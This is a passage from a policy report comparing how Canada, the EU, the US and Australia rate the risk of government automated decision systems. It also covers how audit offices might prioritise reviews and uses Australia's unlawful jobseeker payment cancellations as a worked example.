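The secretariat has since amended the directive, but its 2026 guidance still ties the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement to the level. Under the 2024 requirements, the extra mitigation point would have meant that an official no longer had to make the final decision on each disability payment and the deputy head no longer had to approve the system, though the department would still have needed an expert review. Raw scores from 87 to 99 can drop from Level III to Level II in this way, and scores from 129 to 149 can drop from Level IV to Level III, so a system with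 88 per cent of all possible risk points can avoid the top level.

There is a reasonable case for lowering a system's risk rating to reflect its safeguards, because safeguards do reduce harm and a lower rating gives departments more reason to pay for them. But at this stage the evidence for the safeguards is mostly the department's own account of what it has done, and a lower rating means fewer people who might test that account. Rating the risk without safeguards first, then lowering the rating once someone else has checked them, would keep most of the incentive.

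Adding up points can also hide a severe harm. A system that scored all 60 points on the questions about impact and type of decision, and none elsewhere, would score 36 per cent overall and fall in Level II, where software may decide alone. No real system would score zero on everything else, but this example shows how much the rating depends on features such as where the data came from. A simple remedy would be to place any system able to cause irreversible harm at Level III or above, whatever its total.

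The secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the true one. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because departments get no credit for safeguards they cannot confirm, but it rewards ignorance on risk questions. A team that has not found out how long a wrong decision would affect people gets a lower risk score than one that has found and reported that the effects would last a long time.

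The expert review is also less independent than it may sound. Under the 2024 text, the department selects the experts, who may be contractors or come from another government institution. It can also publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of getting a review. Two of the text's requirements are still better than what many private audits offer. The department must publish the review or a summary, and the government must keep the right to let outsiders test a supplier's code.

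Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the final result. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions change. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that helps manage employment insurance work gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score is too low for a deduction, but the system is in Level I anyway, so it needed no expert review or public notice. That may well be right for software that sorts a workload, but the decision that no outsider needed to look was based only on the department's own answers.

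### The European list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. Annex III lists areas in which certain uses count as high-risk, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential public services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Systems on the list must meet requirements and go through a conformity assessment before use. A list is quicker to apply than a 65-question form, and a developer cannot change the classification by earning points for good record-keeping.

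The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, AI components in use in some of the EU's own large databases before 2 August 2027 have until the end of 2030 to comply. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators explain the postponement by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess systems.

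The same preamble shows that a list of high-risk systems can be incomplete. It warns that bias in AI systems outside the high-risk category can restrict people's rights, for example when the systems assess applications for public permits or licences. The amendment lets organisations that build or use such systems process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to find and correct bias, but it does not add permit and licence tools to the list. The original Act's preamble also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so an averaging formula like Robodebt's would fall outside the Act even if an agency used it to decide on welfare benefits.

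### The American test and its results

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), as the memorandum is titled, defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to government services. It also lists uses presumed to be high-impact, including deciding on benefits, detecting benefit fraud, forecasting crime and assessing the risk that a foreign visitor poses. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it.

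For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. It must also offer people an appeal where appropriate and collect feedback. The impact assessment needs an independent review, but the reviewer works for the same agency and counts as independent if they did not help develop the system. An agency that does not follow these practices must stop using the AI.

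Agencies can avoid the requirements in three ways. An agency can decide that a use on the presumed list does not meet the definition, if an official explains why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Agencies must publish summaries of both kinds of decision and report waivers to OMB within 30 days. Limited pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out "when possible". Vought's memorandum also asks the chief AI officer to champion the agency's use of AI, so the person who grants waivers and certifies pilots has a reason to keep projects moving.

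The definition excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, so an agency can run a faulty benefits formula without meeting any of these requirements. But a very simple statistical model would be covered, because the memorandum says that no system is too simple to count as AI.

US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, of which agencies had labelled 445, or 12.3 per cent, as high-impact. According to Government Executive (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of these, including tools that summarise clinical data and a voice bot for its call centre. More than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risk.

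Those inventories came before the 3 April 2026 deadline for putting the practices in place. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop followed up with 28 agencies. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had withdrawn or retired four others. NASA said that its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor replied. Homeland Security's uses include an app that identifies people from photographs agents take during enforcement operations.

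Independent review is one of the least documented checks. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tabulation, found it in place for 37 of the 445 high-impact systems and in progress for 90, with nothing stated for the other 318. Some of those 318 may have been reviewed, and some of the 445 were not yet in use, but the public cannot rely on a review that the agency has not recorded.

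Waivers have been rare so far. The one FedScoop describes exempted a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the Department of Energy did not classify the tool as high-impact. Agencies seem to have used reclassification more, which removes all the requirements at once. The Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

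### What Australia's policy leaves out

The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025. It binds most of the national government but not the defence and intelligence agencies, according to the agency's *Implementation* (2025) page. Under *Appendix A* and the appendices that follow it, the policy covers any AI that could cause "more than insignificant harm", materially influences an administrative decision, handles personal data, or may significantly affect the public without human review.

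The gap comes from the policy's definition of AI, which it takes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body. Under that definition, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate an output. Software that applies a formula written by an official does not ordinarily infer anything, so it falls outside the policy. Oddly, this means the policy covers a chatbot that handles customers' names but not a debt formula like Robodebt's.

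For the AI that is covered, the agency rates the risk before safeguards, so safeguards do not lower the rating, as they can in Canada. If the rating is high, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *AI use case impact assessment* rules require a board or senior executive to govern the use, and the agency to report it to the DTA and review it at least every 12 months. None of these steps involves an outside assessor. The *Basic information* section of the DTA's assessment form allows a project officer from the team introducing the AI to complete the assessment, and makes expert consultation optional. The form also warns agencies that they generally need express legal authority to automate a decision under an Act. This advice would be valuable for all automated decision-making, but agencies are asked about it only when the system uses AI.

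There are few figures on whether agencies comply. Chaney mentions research from an Australian university centre suggesting that some do not. ANU Cybernetics reproduces a January 2026 statement in which the Department of Social Services, one of the two departments behind Robodebt, described its process for assessing AI uses as "in development", with a target date of 1 December 2026. The policy had already taken effect, but it gives agencies time to introduce some of its requirements, so this was not necessarily a breach.

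### From a tier to a set of checks

The checks attached to a risk tier matter more than its name. In the American and Australian schemes, even the highest-risk systems can be reviewed entirely by people inside the agency. Canada asks for expert review of systems at Level II and above, but lets the department choose the expert.

A stronger scheme would add more independent checks as the possible harm grows. For a tool that reminds people of appointments, the agency could complete a published self-assessment and test the software itself. If the tool also decided who got the earliest appointments, a tester from outside the project could repeat the agency's tests on a sample of cases. For software that calculates pensions, an assessor the agency had not chosen would compare its rules with the law before launch and measure its errors on realistic cases. Software that can cancel someone's only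 income would need all of these checks, plus a second team to repeat part of the work and a body with the power to refuse approval.

A system's tier determines how deeply it is checked, but assessors should decide what to look for based on the kind of system it is. Giving a debt calculator and a facial recognition model the same bias test because both are high-risk would waste much of the assessors' time. Such a test could have missed the income averaging in Robodebt.

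The checks also have to still be adequate if a system's risk tier changes. Canada scores a system again before launch, which is useful because a tool designed to advise officials may have become one that makes decisions for them. An agency that discovers this a week before launch will be under pressure to find a lower score, so it is better to book the outside assessor when the first rating is high.

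### When agencies rate themselves

In all three national schemes the agency does the rating, and a high rating brings it more work and delay. This can affect the results even when officials are honest, because many of the questions call for judgement and people who believe in a project tend to judge it favourably.

The American inventories give some evidence of how ratings change. The previous administration's rules covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, whereas the current rules cover those that are a principal basis for a decision. Brookings was able to match 207 uses from the older high-risk categories to 2025 entries. Of these, 175 were still high-impact under the new rules and agencies had downgraded 32. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half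 of the downgrades, the agency argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses moved to a higher rating.

Most ratings therefore stayed the same, which counts against the idea that agencies relabelled their systems wholesale to avoid the rules. Some of the downgrades look sensible, since an office assistant like Copilot is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. The FBI example is harder to accept because, although software that ranks threats does not determine who is arrested, a human may never look at a threat at the bottom of the list. The labels are also inconsistent between agencies. The Department of Labor's only high-impact use in April 2026 was a tool that removes personal details from documents, and a mistake there seems much less dangerous than one in threat triage.

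Better forms can help. The Australian state of New South Wales has given its agencies a spreadsheet that sorts systems into risk categories and flags the riskier ones for review. According to iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, the state's AI office says the tool cuts assessment time from days to under 30 minutes. It automatically rates public-facing chatbots that collect sensitive personal information as high-risk. Fixed rules like this leave less room for lenient judgement, but the result still depends on what the agency enters.

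Outsiders could check the ratings more directly by rescoring a random sample of systems from the original documents, much as the back-checkers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings. Canada's published scores would also allow a test that takes less work. If departments were adjusting their answers to get lower ratings, unusually many systems would score just below the boundary of a level, like the Gujarat readings just under the pollution limit, or just above 62 mitigation points. Checkers could start with the files in such a cluster, although it would not prove cheating, since departments may honestly add safeguards until they qualify for the deduction.

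Low ratings most need outside review, because a system wrongly placed in the bottom tier otherwise gets no outside check and the error may never come to light. Rescoring a modest random sample can reveal such errors. Suppose a government has 500 low-rated systems, 10 of which belong in a higher tier. If outsiders rescore 50 of the 500 each year, they have about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 10 in the first year. The sample would also give a rough estimate of how common the problem is, which checking high-rated systems could not provide.

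Rescoring does not help with systems that were never rated. If a government's register covers only AI, a sample drawn from it will not include the government's benefits formulas. The simplest fix is to follow Canada and define the scope by the decision, so that agencies have to rate any software that makes or materially shapes an official decision about a person. This would add many harmless programs to the register, but a short first questionnaire could deal with most of them in a few minutes each. They would stay on the register, where outsiders could sample them.

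## Dividing limited assessor time among many systems

Even after agencies have sorted their systems into risk tiers, an audit office will probably have more high-risk systems than it can examine. It has to decide which to check first, how long to spend on each, and how much time to keep for systems that look harmless.

### Why a register comes first

An audit office can rank systems or select them by lottery only if it knows they exist. It needs a register of every system that makes or shapes official decisions, showing the agency, the supplier, the number of decisions a year, and the dates of the last change and the last check. The register should be public so that a claimant or tribunal member who finds an unlisted system can report it.

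Recent evidence suggests that Australian government agencies disclose little about automated decision-making (ADM). In October 2025 the national information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to use ADM. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, all 23 had published the general information about their work that freedom-of-information law requires, but only four (17 per cent) said they used ADM. Another nine mentioned ADM without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it. Some of the ten may not have been using ADM, but the public had no way to tell which.

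The commissioner wants each agency to publish a list of the decisions it uses automated decision-making for. According to the Mondaq summary, from 10 December 2026 agencies' privacy policies must tell people if software makes or strongly influences decisions with serious consequences for them. This duty is wide enough to cover rules-based systems. But the disclosures will be scattered across separate privacy policies, and an audit office would still have to ask agencies for volumes and error rates. It could look for missing systems in software contracts and the statutes that permit automation.

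### Ranking systems by the harm an audit would prevent

With a register, the office can estimate what a day of an assessor's time would achieve on each system:

expected harm avoided per assessor-day = (decisions × error rate × harm per error × chance that the audit finds and fixes the fault) ÷ days needed

The first three terms give the harm the system does in a year. The fourth is included because faults that are found are not always fixed. Blanc (2016), in *From chasing violations to managing risks*, a study of inspections in several countries, describes the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, which killed more than 1,100 people. Inspectors had responded to workers' warnings and ordered the building closed, but the owners ignored the order.

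Suppose an office has 65 assessor-days and reserves 5 of them for a random draw. It is considering three systems, with these invented figures:

| System | Decisions a year | Error rate | Harm per error | Chance of finding and fixing | Days needed | Harm avoided per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa triage | 50,000 | 1% | $1,000 | 60% | 20 | $15,000 |
| Benefit cancellations | 10,000 | 2% | $5,000 | 50% | 40 | $12,500 |
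| Parking permits | 200,000 | 1% | $20 | 80% | 5 | $6,400 |

The benefits system wrongly cancels 200 payments a year, which does $1 million of harm. A 40-day audit has a 50 per cent chance of preventing that harm, so its expected value is $500,000, or $12,500 a day. Visa triage does half as much harm, but its audit comes first because it takes 20 days and has a 60 per cent chance of success, which gives it an expected value of $15,000 a day. The two audits fill the 60 available days and prevent an expected $800,000 of harm.

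Working down the list does not always give the best plan, because a half-finished audit may be worth nothing. With only 45 days, the office would audit visa triage first, have too little time left for benefits, and audit parking permits instead, preventing $332,000 in total. Auditing benefits and permits would take exactly 45 days and prevent $532,000. The office should therefore compare combinations of audits as well as daily values.

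The figures will be rough at first. An agency knows how many decisions it makes, but it knows its error rate only if someone has checked a fair sample. Appeals are a poor substitute for that sample, since only about one Robodebt decision in 2,000 reached the tribunal. If the true error rate for benefit cancellations were 3 per cent, that audit would be worth $18,750 a day and would move to the top.

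### What the random draw is for

Suppose the parking system gets 10 per cent of its decisions wrong. A five-day audit would then prevent $320,000 of harm, or $64,000 a day, which is over four times the daily figure for the visa audit. But the office believes the error rate is 1 per cent, so it puts the system last and never gathers the evidence that would correct the estimate. Complaints may not help either, because few people will dispute $20. Under this plan, only the random draw could reveal the fault.

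With three systems, the draw is certain to pick the parking permits, because the other two are already being audited. A real government might have 200 systems too low on the list to be audited, and a draw for a single five-day audit would give each a one-in-200 chance. For simple decisions, the office could instead spend half a day on each of ten systems, checking 50 past decisions from each. The chance of finding at least three errors in 50 decisions is about 89 per cent if the system's error rate is 10 per cent, but about 1 per cent if the rate is 1 per cent. Finding at least three errors would therefore be a good reason to order a full audit.

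Any one system would still have only a 5 per cent chance of being selected each year. But the results would also help the office judge how far to trust its estimates for the systems it did not select.

### Evidence from factories and workplaces

Random checks take time away from systems that the office already suspects. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this tradeoff in a second experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, this time on the regulator's own inspections instead of hired auditors. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and required that the extra visits be assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself.

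Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator picks plants, using the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters, so that they could separate the effect of extra visits from the effect of choosing plants at random. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator had poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

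If the same ratio held for software, an office that kept 5 of its 65 days for random checks would prevent about 5 per cent less harm in the short run. That seems worthwhile for finding out where the estimates are wrong. Reserving half the days would reduce the harm prevented by about a third, which is much harder to justify. These figures are only a rough guide, because the ratio comes from a model of factories.

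The Gujarat regulator relied on officials' judgement. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, asked whether statistics could do better at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in over half of US states. OSHA surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year. It put roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary inspection list and about 7,000 with the next-highest rates on a secondary list. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, OSHA's software chose among them at random.

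This lottery created a natural experiment, which let the researchers compare workplaces the software had selected with similar ones it had passed over, using 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010. They estimated that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent.

The size of this effect is uncertain. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the research, reports that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a fall of 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries, per inspection. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The estimate is probably smaller partly because some inspections did not follow the lottery. By four years after the year of the draw, OSHA had inspected 78 per cent of the selected workplaces but also 28 per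 cent of the others, which makes the two groups look more alike. The estimate does not adjust for those later visits to the comparison group.

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to predict where inspections would have prevented the most injuries. Inspecting those workplaces could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's method did. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either approach would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. These are estimates from past data, and nobody has tested the new targeting in a trial. But the researchers did check whether their method depended on hindsight, by training their models on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applying them to the lists from 2007 to 2010. They report in their online appendix that the benefits were similar.

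OSHA's method of choosing workplaces to inspect fell short because it relied on past injury rates. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) points out that a bad record does not prove that a workplace is dangerous today, or that an inspection would improve it. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) describes the opposite mistake. Some dangerous firms have low injury rates because they report inaccurately, or because their hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. An audit office that ranked software by the number of complaints would make both mistakes.

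As a partial safeguard, OSHA each year added to its inspection list some workplaces that had not answered the survey or had reported very few injuries, to test whether their data were reliable. An audit office could likewise visit a few agencies that report no errors.

The machine learning itself would be hard to copy. OSHA had thousands of workplaces and a decade of inspection results, whereas a government may have a few hundred very different systems and almost no record of past audits. The researchers also acknowledge concerns about the transparency and fairness of such predictions. An office that criticised agencies for using models they couldn't explain would be open to the same criticism if it chose its targets with one. For now, the lesson from OSHA is to ask where a visit would change the most, even if the office can only estimate the answer roughly.

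### Criticism of risk-based regulation

Regulators call this general approach risk-based regulation. They rank the threats to their objectives and spend most of their time on the largest. Britain has embraced it, and other countries have adopted it for food, finance and the environment. *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) makes some of the best-known criticisms of how it works in practice.

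A hypothetical example of two companies shows why the largest risk may be the wrong target. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk and Millco 80. But Scatterco is disorganised and spread over many sites, so £5,000 of enforcement reduces its risk by only 20 units. The same money removes 60 units at Millco, which has one site and cooperative managers. A regulator that targeted the largest risk first would choose Scatterco and reduce risk by only a third as much.

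The formula avoids this mistake because it counts the harm an audit would prevent. But it creates another problem, which Black and Baldwin foresaw. If a regulator gives uncooperative firms a lower priority, firms have a reason to resist. Suppose obstruction by the benefits agency cuts the chance of finding and fixing a fault from 50 to 20 per cent. The audit's value falls from $12,500 to $5,000 a day, below that of the parking permits, so the agency avoids an audit by obstructing it. Black and Baldwin recommend assessing risk separately from how readily a firm will change. An audit office could estimate the chance of success as if the agency would cooperate, and respond to obstruction with stronger powers instead of fewer audits.

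Black and Baldwin also warn of "model myopia", in which officials stick to risk indicators drawn from the past and miss new kinds of risk. Before the 2007–2009 financial crisis, for example, regulators assumed that packaging loans into securities spread risk safely, when it was concentrating it. The Hampton Review, the 2005 report behind Britain's use of risk-based regulation, recommended a small element of random inspection to test whether risk ratings were right. Black and Baldwin add that random inspections help only if inspectors look beyond the usual framework.

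Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, examine the low-risk sites that make up most of what regulators oversee. They argue that "low risk" means low priority, and that a regulator's budget can influence the label. Divisions may exaggerate their risks to attract money, or a regulator may call only as many risks high as it can afford to manage. Small risks can also add up. One farm that washes some effluent into a river does little damage, but thousands doing the same can pollute it badly, and a regulator that rates each farm separately will miss the problem.

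The same difficulty arises when many agencies buy the same software. If 50 councils each wrongly refuse 20 permits a year, no single council looks worth auditing, but together they make 1,000 mistakes a year that may have a single cause. The register should therefore allow the office to total decisions by product as well as by agency.

Targeting also depends on inspectors' judgement, which can be consistently wrong. Some regulators reviewed their earlier ratings and found that supervisors had overestimated the quality of firms' management and controls by about 30 per cent. An audit office could do a similar check by estimating each system's error rate before the audit and comparing the estimate with the result. If benefit systems regularly had twice the expected error rate, the office could raise its estimates for those it had not yet audited.

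Urgent cases can also disrupt a plan. According to Black and Baldwin, Britain's workplace safety regulator spent about 60 per cent of its inspection resources on investigating accidents before prosecutions. An audit office that assigned all its days in January would have none left for a scandal in June, so it needs to reserve some for urgent cases as well as for the random draw.

Defenders of risk-based regulation reply that regulators cannot enforce every rule everywhere, so they have to set priorities anyway. An interview in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes* makes this point and argues that the approach makes decisions about priorities more explicit and coherent. Blanc offers some evidence that the approach works. Britain has long carried out far fewer workplace safety inspections than Germany, with more emphasis on managing risk and helping firms to comply, yet it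 has had fewer deaths overall and has also done considerably better than France. But Blanc calls this evidence preliminary, since the countries differ in many other ways and he chose them partly because data were available.

Black and Baldwin also want to keep the approach. The second part of *When risk-based regulation aims low* proposes a matrix for matching the type and intensity of regulation to the nature of the risk and of the organisation responsible for it, and a procedure for reviewing the results. For most low-risk government software, this could mean a short questionnaire, automated tests and an occasional random check.

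The critics' strongest argument is against treating a ranking as settled. The OSHA and Gujarat studies both support targeting, but they also found that regulators were using poor information. The sensible response is to keep ranking systems while reserving a small share of assessor time for testing the ranking.

### Harms that resist pricing

The formula can compare errors in parking permits with errors in pensions only because it measures the harm from both in dollars. Measuring harm this way is much harder to defend when an error takes away someone's freedom.

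Suppose software makes 400 recommendations a year about whom to keep in immigration detention, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and each mistake locks someone up for 30 days. An audit would take 30 days and have a 50 per cent chance of finding and fixing the fault. On average, it would prevent 60 days of wrongful detention, or two for each assessor-day. If the office valued a day of freedom at $500, the audit would be worth $1,000 per assessor-day, far less than the parking audit. To match visa triage, the office would have to value a day of freedom at $7,500.

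The office cannot calculate which value is right. Baldwin and Black (2016) argue in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* that deciding which risks matter is unavoidably a moral and political choice, and that putting risks into money terms, as economics does, is only one of several ways to describe them. Some regulators already take the nature of a harm into account. Britain's Office of Fair Trading, for example, rated the impact of home debt collection as high because of what abusive collectors could do to people, even though it posed no threat to the wider market.

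A practical solution is for parliament to name a few harms, such as detention, loss of all income or the removal of a child, and require audits on a fixed schedule for systems that could cause them. The office would schedule those audits first and rank the rest by how much harm each is expected to prevent. It could compare systems within the first group in natural units, such as days of wrongful detention prevented per assessor-day.

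This protection takes assessor time away from other systems. If the detention audit took 30 of the 60 days in the earlier example, the benefits audit would no longer fit. The office could check visa triage and parking permits in the remaining time, preventing $332,000 of expected harm instead of $800,000. People whose benefits had been wrongly cancelled would be among those who lost out, and the harm to them may be no easier to value in dollars. The protected list therefore has to be short, or parliament has to pay for more assessors.

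### When to check a system again

An audit changes a system's place in the ranking. If the office finds and fixes most of the faults in visa triage and the estimated error rate falls from 1 to 0.2 per cent, a repeat audit would be worth only $3,000 a day. The assessors should then move on to another system. But the new estimate applies only while the system and its surroundings stay much the same.

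Black and Baldwin distinguish risks that are stable from those that may change before the next review. They also separate activities that could never do much harm from those that are low-risk only because someone is controlling them. A benefits program may have a low rating because trained staff check every cancellation. If the agency then halves that staff, the risk rises even though the software hasn't changed.

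The office should therefore agree in advance which events will bring a system back for checking. *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, the UK government's risk guidance, recommends agreed triggers for bringing significant issues to senior attention more quickly. It does not cover AI specifically, but the idea is easy to adapt.

A new statute, regulation or court ruling should prompt a check of the system's rules against the law. Legal changes are the easiest to miss because the software keeps working as before. When parliament amends a law, the responsible department could search the register for every system that applies it. A change in data also needs a check, for example when an agency starts using tax records, rewords a question on a form or extends a service to a new group of people. A model that was accurate for city applicants may do badly in remote areas.

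Changes to the program or model are more frequent, and a full audit after each one would exhaust the budget. The office could keep a set of test cases from the first audit and require the agency to run them on each new version. A short note in the register might be enough if no result changed, but an assessor would look into it if even a few pensions changed without a legal reason. A model should be tested on recent cases whenever it is retrained or replaced, or when the score at which it flags someone for investigation is changed, because the old cases may no longer resemble the people it now affects.

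Agencies may fail to report changes, sometimes because a supplier has updated its product without telling them. The office could store a digital fingerprint of the version it audited, which is a short code computed from the program's files that changes if the files do. Comparing it with the fingerprint of the version in use would reveal an unreported update within seconds. This check would not detect a change in the law or in the people applying, so systems with no reported changes should stay in the random draw too.

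## Reviewing the code against the law

After an audit office selects a rules-based system to check, an assessor can compare the system's code and business rules with the statute. Such a review is especially effective at finding the kind of fault that occurred in an Australian scheme that penalises jobseekers.

### From a statute to a line of code

A lawyer first lists every separate rule in the statute and regulations: who qualifies, what the agency must prove, which time limits apply, and where an official has a choice. The list has to come from the law itself, because the agency's summary may contain the same mistake as the code.

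The assessor then traces each legal rule forward from the statute to the code, to find any that the program leaves out. Agencies usually turn a statute into a policy manual for staff, the manual into business rules (precise instructions for programmers), and the business rules into code. Someone can misread the law at any of these stages. A table called a traceability matrix, with one row for each legal rule, records where the rule appears. The assessor also works backwards, looking for the legal power behind everything the program can do to a person, such as stopping a payment, to find actions that no law permits.

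The assessor next tests the program on invented people whose circumstances fall close to a legal boundary or call for an official's judgement. The assessor works out the right result for each person from the statute and compares it with the program's result. If the expected results came from the business rules, the test would only confirm that the programmers had followed their instructions.

Finally, the assessor compares the dated record of changes to the program (the change log) with the dates the law changed. A change in the law with no matching change in the program is sometimes harmless, but someone should be able to explain it.

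Suppose a by-law says that a council must cancel a resident's parking permit after three unpaid fines. The program contains these lines:

```
if unpaid_fines >= 3:
    cancel_permit()
```

On 1 July the council replaces "must" with "may". The row in the traceability matrix then looks like this:

| Stage | Before 1 July | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| By-law | The council must cancel at three unpaid fines | The council may cancel at three unpaid fines |
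| Policy manual | Cancel at three | Unchanged |
| Business rule | If unpaid fines are three or more, cancel | Unchanged |
| Code | Cancels automatically | Unchanged |

The program became unlawful on 1 July, when the new by-law took effect, although nobody had changed the code. A programmer who tested it against the business rule would find nothing wrong. An assessor might test it with the case of a nurse who got three fines while she was in hospital. The new by-law requires someone to consider whether losing the permit is a suitable response, but the program cancels it at once.

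Replacing the second line with an instruction to refer the case to an official would fix only part of the problem. The manual also has to state that officials have a choice, and their screen has to let them keep the permit in force and record why. Otherwise they may approve every cancellation out of habit. An audit of results alone could miss the fault, because an official might well have cancelled most of these permits anyway.

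### How the jobseeker penalties worked

Australia made this mistake with the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of penalties for unemployed people who miss appointments, job applications or other compulsory tasks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) gives the main account of what went wrong. The framework began in July 2018 and uses rules-based software. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for it. Services Australia, which ran Robodebt when it was called the Department of Human Services, pays the benefits and decides the financial penalties. Private companies supervise most of the jobseekers.

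Everyone starts in a Green Zone. A person who misses a task without a valid reason can get a demerit and move to the Warning Zone. After three demerits, the company interviews the person to check that the tasks are suitable. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment, and if it considers the person capable of the tasks, the person enters the Penalty Zone. The first failure there costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. Most recipients had few other resources. A single person's payment was normally no more than $836.50 a fortnight, below one estimate of the poverty line for a single adult, $978.

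At the third failure, a Services Australia official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found no excuse and recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment automatically. This matched the statute, under which the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". The government told parliament that a penalty might have no practical effect or be the wrong response, for example when someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. An official who found no reasonable excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. The software had no step for this and officials did not consider it, so recording the failure still cancelled the payment.

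Australian social security law allows computers to make decisions, and the courts have not clearly settled whether a human must personally exercise every discretion. But that uncertainty could not make these cancellations lawful, because neither an official nor the program had exercised the discretion. The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were contrary to law.

The agencies had made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, by the time DEWR stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024. (The Ombudsman's first report prints the footnote mark 2 right after "964", so the figure can look like 9,642.) The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), adds that 46 per cent of those affected were First Nations people, who made up about 16 per cent of people using the service. Nearly a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability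 such as mental illness, homelessness or a cognitive impairment.

### Why the agencies' own checks missed it

DEWR had itself given the instructions for drafting the amendment, but its policy team and the lawyers didn't check their assumptions with each other. The policy team thought the lawyers knew that cancellation was automatic, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording required. The lawyers later said that the wording was never designed to support automation.

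Services Australia raised the issue in April 2021, while the bill was still a draft. It asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a meeting "critically important". The two met within days. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not to change them, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no record of Services Australia pursuing the issue further. The memorandum accompanying the bill also reflected this intention, so even an outside reviewer who relied on it instead of the words of the Act could have gone wrong.

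The routine checks had the same weakness. DEWR tested each software release against its business rules. Services Australia had a quality-checking system for finding decisions without legal support, but the system was unlikely to flag the automatic cancellations because the agency assumed they were lawful. Under their agreement, Services Australia had to send DEWR case studies of penalties only when DEWR needed them.

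The 2022 Act also required DEWR's secretary, its most senior official, to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on matters such as fairness, bias and privacy in online employment services. More than three years later, DEWR still had no framework. It had put off a draft after the Robodebt inquiry to stay consistent with the government's wider work on automated decision-making (ADM). The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have issued the rules and revised them later.

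Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations by chance in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally request advice and received a draft in March 2024, but let the cancellations continue until July, leaving jobseekers to bear the risk that it was acting unlawfully. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations as soon as it learned of the risk, but was clear that it should have stopped them soon after receiving the draft.

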